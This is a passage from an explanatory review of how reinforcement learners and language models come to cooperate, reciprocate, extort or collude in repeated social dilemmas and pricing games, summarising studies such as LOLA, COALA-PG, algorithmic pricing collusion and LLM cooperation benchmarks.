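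The imitators also cooperated less perfectly in Coins than amTFT does. Eccles and colleagues suggest that amTFT's sharp switches between two policies give a learning partner a clearer signal. They see three obstacles to using amTFT in more complex games: the designer may have no simulator, cooperation may be a matter of degree, and a group may have many equally good ways to cooperate. In Cleanup, for example, some agents have to clean while others eat, but several divisions of labour give the same total reward.

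Their own method requires the players to have the same actions, observations and payoffs, because the imitator uses what it has learned about the innovator's actions to judge its own. In Coins, they had to swap the colours the innovator saw to make the two positions equivalent.

### Help that cannot be returned directly

Players in unequal positions may be unable to repay a player who helped them. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, studied four agents in separate rooms. An agent loses 1 point by collecting a coin of another agent's colour, and the owner of that colour gains 2. In the circular version, A's room contains only B's coins, B's room only C's, C's only D's and D's only A's. If all four collect coins at the same rate, each nets 1 point for every coin it collects. But B can never repay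 A, so an ordinary tit-for-tat agent in A's position sees no cooperation from B and stops helping.

One alternative is to help whenever somebody helped you in the last round. This can sustain the circle, but it punishes slowly and harms the wrong players. If C stops helping D, then D stops helping A, A stops helping B, and finally B stops helping C. This takes three rounds, and D, A and B all lose reward before C does.

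Le Gléau and colleagues' agent instead keeps a graph with an arrow for each player who can help another. It reduces the capacity of arrows that lead to defectors, then uses a network algorithm to find the greatest flow of help from the agent back to itself. B can therefore respond to C directly, and the agents can use a smaller circle without C if one exists. The table gives results for the circular game in points per 100 steps. "Incentive" is what one player gains by cooperating when the other three use the strategy, and "safety" is what a player gains by using the strategy instead of defecting when everyone else defects.

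| Strategy | Total for all four players | Incentive | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learning | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

When playing with each other, graph-based agents did almost as well as unconditional cooperators, and defectors could hardly exploit them. However, this success depended on knowing who had cooperated with whom, which was harder for the agent to work out than how to respond. In a separate test of one version of the agent, the incentive was 14.5 when the researchers supplied this information and −16.0 when the agent had to infer it from the other players' actions. Safety fell from 0.3 to −14.1. Total payoff fell only from 64.9 to 57.9, so the agents still cooperated with each other, but they resisted defectors hardly better than unconditional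 cooperators did.

The amount of training required is another limit, because the designer trains a separate policy for each combination of players that an agent might want to benefit. The number of combinations doubles with every additional player, from 16 for four players to 1,024 for ten.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) provides new games for testing such agents, including exchanges in which one side has more bargaining power. Agents in its reciprocity games remember a limited number of recent actions. They increase sanctions while a partner keeps defecting and reduce them when cooperation resumes. This allows graded responses, unlike a switch between two policies.

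### Reputation in place of retaliation

If players have public reputations, a group doesn't have to rely on the victim to punish a defector. Each later partner can refuse to help the defector and still help everyone else, so only the defector is punished. But this makes learning harder, because an agent's action now affects its rewards only through what other players report and how third parties respond to those reports.

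*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) presents a selfish learner for this situation. In each round, one player chooses how much to give another, which lowers the donor's own reward, and the recipient then sends a public signal about the donor. The learner uses only public observations to model how the other players give and signal. It then calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its reputation, its later partners' gifts and, through them, its own reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. It receives no extra reward for cooperating.

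In the main test, the learner reached 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation, the same as when it had direct access to the other players' policies. It learned whom to help and what signals to send. Several standard learning methods instead settled on giving everyone the same response. So did LR2, a 2025 method by Ren and colleagues that adjusts an agent's rewards according to its reputation.

Lin and colleagues tested their learner in populations that already followed fixed norms for rewarding and refusing help. Under one norm, Stern Judging, players earn a good reputation by refusing to help someone with a bad reputation, and a bad reputation by helping them. A newcomer to such a population does worse by giving to everyone or to no one than by giving selectively. The learner therefore had to find a good response to existing reciprocity, which is easier than establishing reciprocity among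 other selfish learners.

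## Whether selfish learners find reciprocity unaided

The learning agents described so far had help with reciprocity, either from a rule or reward that their designers built in or from partners who already reciprocated. Two selfish learners that start with no strategy lack this help. Each changes its behaviour to raise its own payoff while the other does the same.

### Learners that could reciprocate but defect

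Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied agents that use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation and updates the estimates from experience. Lerer and Peysakhovich cite this work to argue that learners with a memory do not necessarily use it to maintain cooperation. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues studied independent learners in more complex games. The learners' neural networks had no memory of earlier steps, so the learners could reciprocate only if the current observation revealed what the partner had done. Their defection is therefore weak evidence about how learners with a memory would behave.

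Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a more direct test. Their learners remembered the last round, so they could represent tit-for-tat, Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Each game began as if both players had just cooperated, and had a 5% chance of ending after every round. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one player defected, the defector got w and the cooperator got −1.5w. The learners used policy gradients, which means they estimated how a small change in each response probability would affect their own payoff, then adjusted the probabilities to raise it.

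Cooperation emerged reliably only when w was so low that the game was no longer a social dilemma. The risk of being exploited does not explain this well. For example, when w is 2, cooperation is worth trying if the partner is at least 14% likely to play Grim trigger, and people usually learn to cooperate when the risk is that low. Estimation errors are not the main cause either. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave selfish learners exact gradients in a game where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. The learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs.

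### Why mutual defection attracts them

Suppose Bob cooperates with probability p after Ann cooperates and with probability q after she defects. With the standard payoffs, she averages 3p over a long match by always cooperating and 1 + 4q by always defecting. Cooperation is better only if

3p > 1 + 4q.

If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, this holds one time in six. A new learner usually responds similarly to both moves, so p and q are close and Ann learns to defect.

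Bob could make cooperation more rewarding for her by raising p and lowering q, but his own learning does not lead him to do so. As long as her next move hardly depends on his, he gets a higher payoff by defecting even after she has cooperated, so he lowers p as well. Rewarding her would benefit him later, once she had learned to cooperate in response, but a naive learner ignores this benefit because it treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. When both players defect nearly all the time, they also rarely see what follows cooperation, so they almost stop learning about it.

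Simulated evolution can escape this trap because a few tit-for-tat mutants may meet one another and gain more than they lose to defectors. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this argument does not apply to a pair of learners. Ann has only one partner, and becoming slightly more reciprocal gains her nothing unless he already responds to it.

### Pricing algorithms that appear to punish

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from economics. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had selfish Q-learners set prices for competing firms. In the basic version, two firms each choose one of 15 prices in every period and can remember both prices from the previous period. After choosing price a in situation s, earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, a learner updates its estimate by

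Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the prices a′ it could choose next. At first it often picks prices at random, but it experiments less and less over time.

These firms face a social dilemma. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.93. If they could choose only between these two prices, each would earn 0.34 when both set the high price and 0.22 when both set the low one. If only one set the low price, it would earn 0.37 and the other 0.12. The discount factor is 0.95, so the threat of retaliation could easily sustain the high price.

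The learners typically settled on prices somewhat below the price that would maximize joint profit but well above the one-shot equilibrium. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The rival then cut its own price, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. This resembles a short punishment of the kind used in the folk theorem. If it was one, the firms discovered it by trial and error. With three or four firms, prices were lower but still high. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of this research, the learners competed when they could not see each other's prices or discounted the future heavily, as one would expect if reciprocity kept prices high.

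High prices alone do not prove reciprocity. Learners that have no memory and ignore the future cannot punish anyone, but Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which such learners restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones with a memory.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose Ann and Bob are memoryless Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, care only about the current round, and use a learning rate of 0.15. Both have been defecting, so their estimates for defection fall towards 1. If both still have an estimate of 2 for cooperation from earlier experiments, they switch to cooperation once their estimates for defection drop below 2. They then get 3 in every round, and their estimates for cooperation rise towards 3. If Ann now tries defecting once, she gets 5, but this raises her estimate for defection only from about 2 to 2.45. She goes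 back to cooperating although nobody has punished her. She would have to defect about three times in quick succession to learn that it pays, and by then she may rarely experiment.

### The dispute over punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined whether punishment deters price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in nearly the same market, then stopped the learning and studied the resulting strategies. The original behavior appeared again. After a forced price cut, the rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both firms returned to their earlier pricing pattern in 1,006. In 92% of pairs, the single cut lost money for the firm that made it.

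But the rivals responded in much the same way when a firm raised its price. In 960 pairs they cut their price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, although a higher price from a competitor benefits them. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response. This makes it less likely that the firms had learned to respond to defection in particular, but it does not refute the original interpretation, because a punishment strategy may in principle react to any departure from the agreed price. The return to high prices is also weak evidence, because in 914 pairs the strategies led back to the same pattern from every possible combination of prices.

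The more serious problem is that a better-planned deviation would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each firm's best response to its partner's final strategy and found that it would raise profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one firm could have gained by changing its strategy. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the path of play, but few were subgame perfect. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed period with regular resets, which may explain part of the difference.

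The strategies also depended heavily on the partner, unlike tit-for-tat, which a player could have used with a new partner. On a scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 is the joint maximum, pairs that had trained together scored 0.67, while firms from different training runs, paired without further learning, scored 0.13. In the original study, rematched firms that kept learning also lost most of their extra profit at first but later recovered part of it.

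Changes to the learning method can also remove the high prices. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted learners reach competitive prices if they also update their estimates for prices they did not choose. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learners that experimented enough. These results suggest that many learners keep prices high because they fail to discover profitable price cuts.

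Some selfish learners do seem to find stable collusive strategies. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that firms using average-reward soft actor-critic, a more advanced method than Q-learning, reached collusive prices in some runs with strategies that were best responses to each other. They also learned much faster than Q-learners, which need hundreds of thousands of periods. The paper explains that random experimentation doesn't teach collusion because a rival that sets prices at random cannot punish anyone, so the best response to it is to compete. Reciprocity among selfish price-setters is possible but far from certain, and a price that recovers after a forced cut is not enough to establish it.

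### Taking the partner's learning into account

A selfish learner could reach cooperation more reliably if it considered how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns. Foerster and colleagues built this idea into a learning rule, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Let a and b be the parameters of Ann's and Bob's policies, and let V_A and V_B be their expected payoffs. If Ann is a naive learner, she changes a in the direction that raises V_A(a, b). With LOLA, she also considers how changing a will affect the way Bob updates b.

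1. It predicts that Bob will take one naive learning step, Δb = η ∂V_B/∂b, where η is his step size.
2. It aims to maximise its payoff after that step, V_A(a, b + Δb). For a small step this is approximately V_A(a, b) + Δb × ∂V_A/∂b.
3. It works out how this value changes with a, including the effect of a on Bob's step, and holds ∂V_A/∂b constant.

With a step size of β for Ann, the result is

change in a = β[∂V_A/∂a + η × ∂V_A/∂b × ∂²V_B/∂a∂b].

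The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∂V_A/∂b is how much Ann gains if Bob changes his policy, and ∂²V_B/∂a∂b is how much a change in her policy alters the direction in which he learns.

Suppose Bob cooperates with probability b in every round, and Ann cooperates with probability a if he has just cooperated and never if he has just defected. Her parameter a therefore measures how strongly she reciprocates. In a long match with the standard payoffs,

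V_A = 1 + 4b − ab − ab² and V_B = 1 − b + 4ab − ab².

At a = b = 1/2, the first term of the update is −0.75, so a naive Ann reciprocates less. The second term is η × 3 × 3 = 9η, so a LOLA learner reciprocates more if η is above 1/12. Near mutual defection, the first term is close to 0 and the second is close to 16η, so LOLA moves away from defection. Once a exceeds about 1/4, Bob gains by cooperating more. With LOLA, Ann still cares only about her own payoff, but she also counts the future benefit that a naive learner leaves out.

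Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA learners usually arrived at tit-for-tat. In the test with exact gradients, 81% of their play was consistent with tit-for-tat, compared with 21% for naive learners, and their average payoff was −1.06, compared with −1.98. When LOLA learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, their average payoff was −1.17. The next table gives Ann's average payoff for each combination of learning rules in another test with exact gradients.

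| Ann's learning rule | Bob is a naive learner | Bob uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA is better for Ann in both columns, so a selfish owner choosing between these two rules should use it. A more elaborate version, designed for a partner that uses LOLA, gained nothing against ordinary LOLA. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary could exploit LOLA in other ways, for example by searching more widely for a strategy.

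To use LOLA, Ann must know Bob's parameters, payoffs, learning rule and step size. If she can't see his parameters, she can estimate his policy from his moves, but this worked less well in Coins. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while those that had to estimate them did so about 60% of the time. Learners that take every coin they can would do so about half the time.

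The prediction about Bob is also wrong whenever he uses LOLA himself. *COLA* (2022) calls such learners "arrogant" because each expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return. It adds that LOLA may move away from outcomes that are stable for ordinary learners. Two LOLA learners each base their updates on a wrong prediction about the other, so their success needs further explanation.

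### Learning to shape without a formula

In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues introduced Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which treats a series of matches as one long game and does not require differentiating through the partner's learning step. Bob updates his policy between matches, and Ann's agent chooses its behaviour in each match to maximise its total payoff over the series. By trial and error, the agent can discover that some behaviour in early matches makes Bob more cooperative in later ones. It can respond to what Bob has learned during a series, but the designer trains it over many series against new partners. In simple games, the agent still observes both players' policies.

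Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, put both levels into a single network with a long memory. The agent has to infer what kind of partner it faces using only its own observations over many matches. Their training method, COALA-PG, also corrects an error in how earlier methods assign credit. Suppose Bob plays 100 matches in parallel and then makes one update based on all of them. Ann's move in one match brings her an immediate payoff in that match only and has a small effect on his update, but the update changes his behaviour in all 100 matches that follow. M-FOS gives too much weight to the immediate payoff, so it can miss the benefit of influencing Bob. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

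### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why agents that shape each other may cooperate. They started by pairing a learning-aware agent with a naive learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The learning-aware agent learned to extort the naive learner, making cooperation the naive learner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains for itself. It learned this even when it started by always defecting, because it could observe how its behaviour changed what the naive learner did next.

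They then trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative. For example, if both players use the extortion strategy described earlier, which gives its user twice the other player's surplus above mutual defection, they start at mutual defection with no surplus. Ann can then raise her own surplus only by changing her strategy in a way that raises Bob's by twice as much. She gains by becoming more cooperative, and Bob has the same incentive, so their strategies move from extortion towards mutual cooperation.

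Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other kept defecting. They could not observe naive learners adjusting to their behaviour, so they never discovered that rewarding cooperation was in their own interest. In a group that also contained naive learners, the learning-aware agents moved away from constant defection because they could benefit from extorting the naive learners. When they played other learning-aware agents, however, it was worthwhile to give in to extortion. The learning-aware agents ended up cooperating with each other but still exploited the naive learners.

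This account also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA learner imagines a naive partner that starts from Bob's actual policy and takes a few learning steps. After one step, the imagined partner still behaves much like Bob, so Ann responds both to his present strategy and to how he might learn. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of imagined steps. With 20 steps, the imagined partner behaved little like Bob, and two LOLA learners tried to extort each other and got low payoffs. Adding the missing incentive to respond to Bob's actual policy improved the result.

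COALA-PG agents also cooperated with each other in CleanUp-Lite, the river-cleaning game. They divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods and zapped each other less. With naive partners, they did less of the cleaning. All of this follows from maximising their own payoffs, but an agent that cared only about its payoff in the current match would have no reason to influence what its partner learns for the next one.

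### Random partners in place of naive learners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that cooperation can emerge without separate naive learners in the group. Their agents played half of their matches against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Each match lasted 100 rounds. The agents remembered the whole match so far, but nobody told them which kind of partner they had. Two different learning methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other, in ten runs each.

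The fixed strategies did not teach cooperation directly, because under this experiment's payoffs only about 7% of such random strategies reward constant cooperation more than constant defection in a long match. The agents had to learn to work out a partner's strategy within a match and adapt to it. An agent that adapts quickly is open to extortion, because a partner can reward it for cooperating. So it takes the place of the naive learner, although its network does not change during the match.

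Weis and colleagues tested each part of this explanation.

1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. It learned to find good responses to new partners within a match.
2. They stopped this agent's training and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, within each match as well as from one match to the next.

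The agents learned to defect against each other when they received a label identifying a learning partner and the exact move probabilities of a fixed one. They also learned to defect when they trained without the fixed strategies. Agents that know they face another learner can defect against it while still responding well to everyone else. Without labels, they have to test each partner, which makes them responsive to one another.

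The cooperation in these results appears to depend on the training procedure and may also depend on the learners' limited ability. With advantage actor-critic, the more standard of the two methods, some pairs of extortioners cooperated at first and then returned to defection, though the mixed training of the main experiment may be more stable than the separate third step. The matches also had a fixed length of 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat as a substitute for an endless game because their small networks behave as if there were no last round. A more capable learner might discover that defecting at the end increases its reward, and cooperation could then break down.

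### A learned rule that cooperates and exploits

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer search to find the learning rule itself. Its system, DUOS, trains a network to compute changes to an agent's response probabilities from a record of the agent's last match and the agent's own payoffs. The network does not receive the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule. The trained rule stays fixed, and each agent that uses it starts with a random policy and learns over 50 matches of 20 rounds each.

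In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% of the final rounds. Agents from different training runs did about as well, so they were not merely relying on an arrangement specific to one pair, as the pricing algorithms did. Against a naive learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. DUOS kept the naive learner cooperating by changing its own behaviour over time, not by playing a fixed strategy that rewarded cooperation. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy unchanged from the first match on, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

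The cooperation between copies is not evidence of what purely selfish training produces. In training, 40% of the series were between copies, and there Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of the two agents' payoffs. This removes the dilemma, because cooperating earns an agent more credit whatever its partner does, even in a single round. The agent gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the partner cooperates, and 2.5 instead of 1 if the partner defects. In the series against naive learners, another 40%, DUOS received credit only for its own payoff, so the exploitation does result from a selfish objective.

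A selfish owner might still want to use DUOS. In a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with eight other learning methods, it had the highest average payoff, 2.18 a round, although it scored less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. In Coins, where its rule amounted to ordinary selfish learning, it came third of five.

### Which results other researchers could reproduce

Before their tournament, Lee and colleagues set pass marks, then tested whether their versions of earlier methods reproduced the published results. LOLA's exact results were almost the same, at −1.04 for LOLA learners and −1.98 for naive ones. Lee and colleagues excluded two later shaping methods from the tournament because they failed. Advantage Alignment failed in all six attempts, while LOQA passed in one of three attempts with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. A third method,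 Reciprocator, failed in all eight attempts with the formula in its paper but passed in all eight with its released code.

These failures show that cooperation between selfish learners can depend on details that a published description leaves out. They do not prove that the original results were wrong. For example, the code released for Advantage Alignment did not include its Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it and guess at some details.

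The evidence for mutual extortion has the same problem. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG, which has no released code, and confirmed that it learns to exploit naive learners, but they could not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found in mixed groups. Experiments by Weis and colleagues support the same mechanism with different learning methods, but they come from the same Google research team as the original result.

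The tournament offers some independent support. M-FOS, SHAPER (a related method) and the rebuilt COALA-PG had trained only against naive learners. When they played one another, they averaged between 1.18 and 1.42 a round, not far above the 1 from mutual defection. Lee and colleagues also trained pairs of M-FOS agents, first mostly against naive learners and then increasingly against each other. These agents averaged 2.99. The theory of mutual extortion predicts that cooperation develops in this order. In Coins, the same training passed its check in only one of three runs.

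## Language models in repeated dilemmas

The learners in the previous section learned about a game mainly from the payoffs they received. A language model has already processed a lot of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and human cooperation, and an experimenter can give it an objective in one sentence. In most of the experiments below, the experimenters did not train the model on the game. They explained the rules in the prompt and told it to maximise its own points. If the model follows that instruction well, it should cooperate when doing so earns it more points overall and defect otherwise.

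Early findings conflicted on how forgiving language models are. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which models could cooperate in games of fixed length but often became unforgiving after a defection. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Fontana and colleagues (2025) found earlier models more forgiving than people and less inclined to retaliate.

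### Six models and four dilemmas

For their CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-4o from 2024 and five models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning before each answer. The prompts gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1. Models stated a probability for each move, and a computer drew the move using those probabilities. Every combination of models played three times.

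The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, each of three players either kept a point or gave it up so that every player got half a point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5, and both received the lower number. If the numbers differed, the player who named the lower one got 2 points more and the other got 2 less. In the trust game, both players got 10 if the first invested and the second shared the proceeds. If the second kept everything, the second got 20 and the first got nothing. If neither cooperated, each got 4.

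In the repeated versions, another round followed with probability 0.8, and players saw the last three rounds. In two other versions, players met a random new partner each round. In one, they saw only the partner's recent record, and in the other, they also saw the records of the players that partner had met. The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The second column, calculated from the game's payoffs, is the lowest δ at which the threat of permanent defection sustains full cooperation.

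| Game | Lowest δ for cooperation | One round | Repeated | Repeated, after selection | New partners, own record | New partners, extended record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
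| Average | | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. With the same selfish instruction, the same models cooperated much more in repeated games. Most of this cooperation therefore depended on repetition, as selfish reciprocity predicts, rather than on a general habit of being helpful.

The average is 0.59, but results differ greatly between games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. A match lasts only five rounds on average at δ = 0.8, so there is little time to recover from a first-round defection.

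For the selection column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population whose members gradually switch to higher-scoring models. They used the payoffs already measured and didn't retrain any model. The simulation started with equal shares of all six models and ran for 1,000 steps. In the one-round games, selection lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02. In the repeated games, it raised the payoff to 0.99, because models that cooperated well with each other and with themselves displaced the rest. A selfish user choosing among these six for repeated games would therefore have good reason to pick a cooperative one. But the simulation included only general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that the final population could resist an agent designed to exploit it.

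Models cooperated much less when partners changed. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so a good record brought little reward. The models cooperated less when they were given the extended records, which in theory should help players distinguish justified punishment from unprovoked defection.

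### The chance of another round

Tewolde and colleagues varied δ in the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether the models weighed the future as the folk theorem assumes. A player has much more reason to cooperate at δ = 0.9 than at 0.7, because the expected number of later rounds in which a Grim trigger partner could retaliate rises from 2.3 to 9. The models' averages did not rise accordingly. On the same scale, they were 0.86 at δ = 0.7, 0.77 at 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.9.

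This is only weak evidence that the models were not calculating. All three values of δ are above the threshold of 1/2, so a player who expected its partner to reciprocate would cooperate at each of them. Only a player unsure of its partner should become more cooperative as δ rises. At δ = 0.7, such a player should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 43% likely to play Grim trigger, compared with 11% at δ = 0.9.

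Two other results are harder to explain as calculation. When partners changed and players saw only each partner's own record, average payoffs fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.32 at δ = 0.9, although a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable. The models also did much worse in the Traveler's Dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma requires the least patience of any of the games and is less risky. At δ = 0.8, a player has reason to cooperate in the Traveler's Dilemma if they think the partner is at least about 13% likely to reciprocate, compared with 25% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

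A better test would use values of δ on both sides of the threshold. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this in a series of tournaments with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Language models played against one another and against ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and Grim trigger. The prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

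| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

Steady cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two conditions, where δ is 0.9 and 0.75, but not in the third, where it is 0.25. In the third condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less, as a selfish player should, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before. The tournament had five phases, and successful agents multiplied after each one. In the third condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 agents, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

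Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and cooperation rates depend partly on how many defectors a model meets. But most matches in the 75% condition lasted a single round, so retaliation cannot explain a difference between 2% and 96%. Evidently, only some models respond to how long a match is likely to last. Models also differ in whether they respond to a known ending, as Affonso found with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

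Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how models responded to the previous round. The next table shows their probability of cooperating in the tournaments with a 10% chance of ending.

| Last round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Only the model defected | 100% | 0% | 20% | 33% |
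| Both defected | 0% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Both models were closer to Grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. After defecting against a cooperator, they usually defected again, and they seldom tried to end mutual defection. However, these probabilities changed with the opponents. In a tournament limited to language models, a random player and a program that guesses its partner's strategy, GPT-4o mini cooperated 47% of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 63% for Claude 3 Haiku and only 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini finished with six of the 20 agents, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

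### Longer memories

If models are slow to forgive, a longer record of past play may make cooperation harder to restore. Liu and colleagues tested this with seven open-weight models in the same four games. Two or three copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99% probability that another round would follow. The models saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. Copies that saw no history mostly defected, but cooperation usually rose sharply when they could see one or two rounds.

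According to the paper, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives some of the results as percentages of cooperative moves.

| Game and model | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Mistral-7B | 97% | 96% | 85% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, the other five models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
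| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 32% | 10% |

These results are compatible with those of Tewolde and colleagues, who found no clear effect of showing two, three or four rounds in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Five of the seven models tested by Liu and colleagues were also unaffected in that game. Most of the large declines occurred in other games or with longer histories, which the earlier comparison did not cover. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors and the same set of games. An important difference is that Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models, while Liu and colleagues mostly paired copies of the same model.

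A longer record is more likely to contain a defection. If each of two players defects by accident 1% of the time, a record of two rounds contains at least one accident 4% of the time, and a record of 80 rounds does 80% of the time. A player that reacts to any visible defection will therefore punish far less often with the shorter record. Theorists found a similar advantage in strategies with bounded recall, where old disagreements stop affecting play.

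Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record mattered or only its length. In the trust game, they still showed the models 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. The models were therefore responding to the record's content, as reciprocators should, but many of them gave old defections too much weight.

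In another test, agents with a two-round memory played with agents with an 80-round memory. With Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. Longer memories also reduced the total payoff. A selfish owner may still prefer a long memory, because an agent that defects more than its partner can earn more from the match even as the total falls.

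Removing the written reasoning before each move generally made cooperation less sensitive to the number of past rounds shown. The largest difference was for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, where, with 80 rounds visible, it cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% when it answered directly. This is an extreme case because Liu and colleagues chose, for each model, the game in which reasoning made the most difference. Copies of a model that always cooperate with each other might also be easy for a defector to exploit.

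Liu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training Mistral-7B on reasoning from the public goods game that emphasised long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, which was not part of the training. They selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to think ahead or simply to cooperate. Matches against a constant defector would help distinguish these explanations.

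### Gossip among strangers

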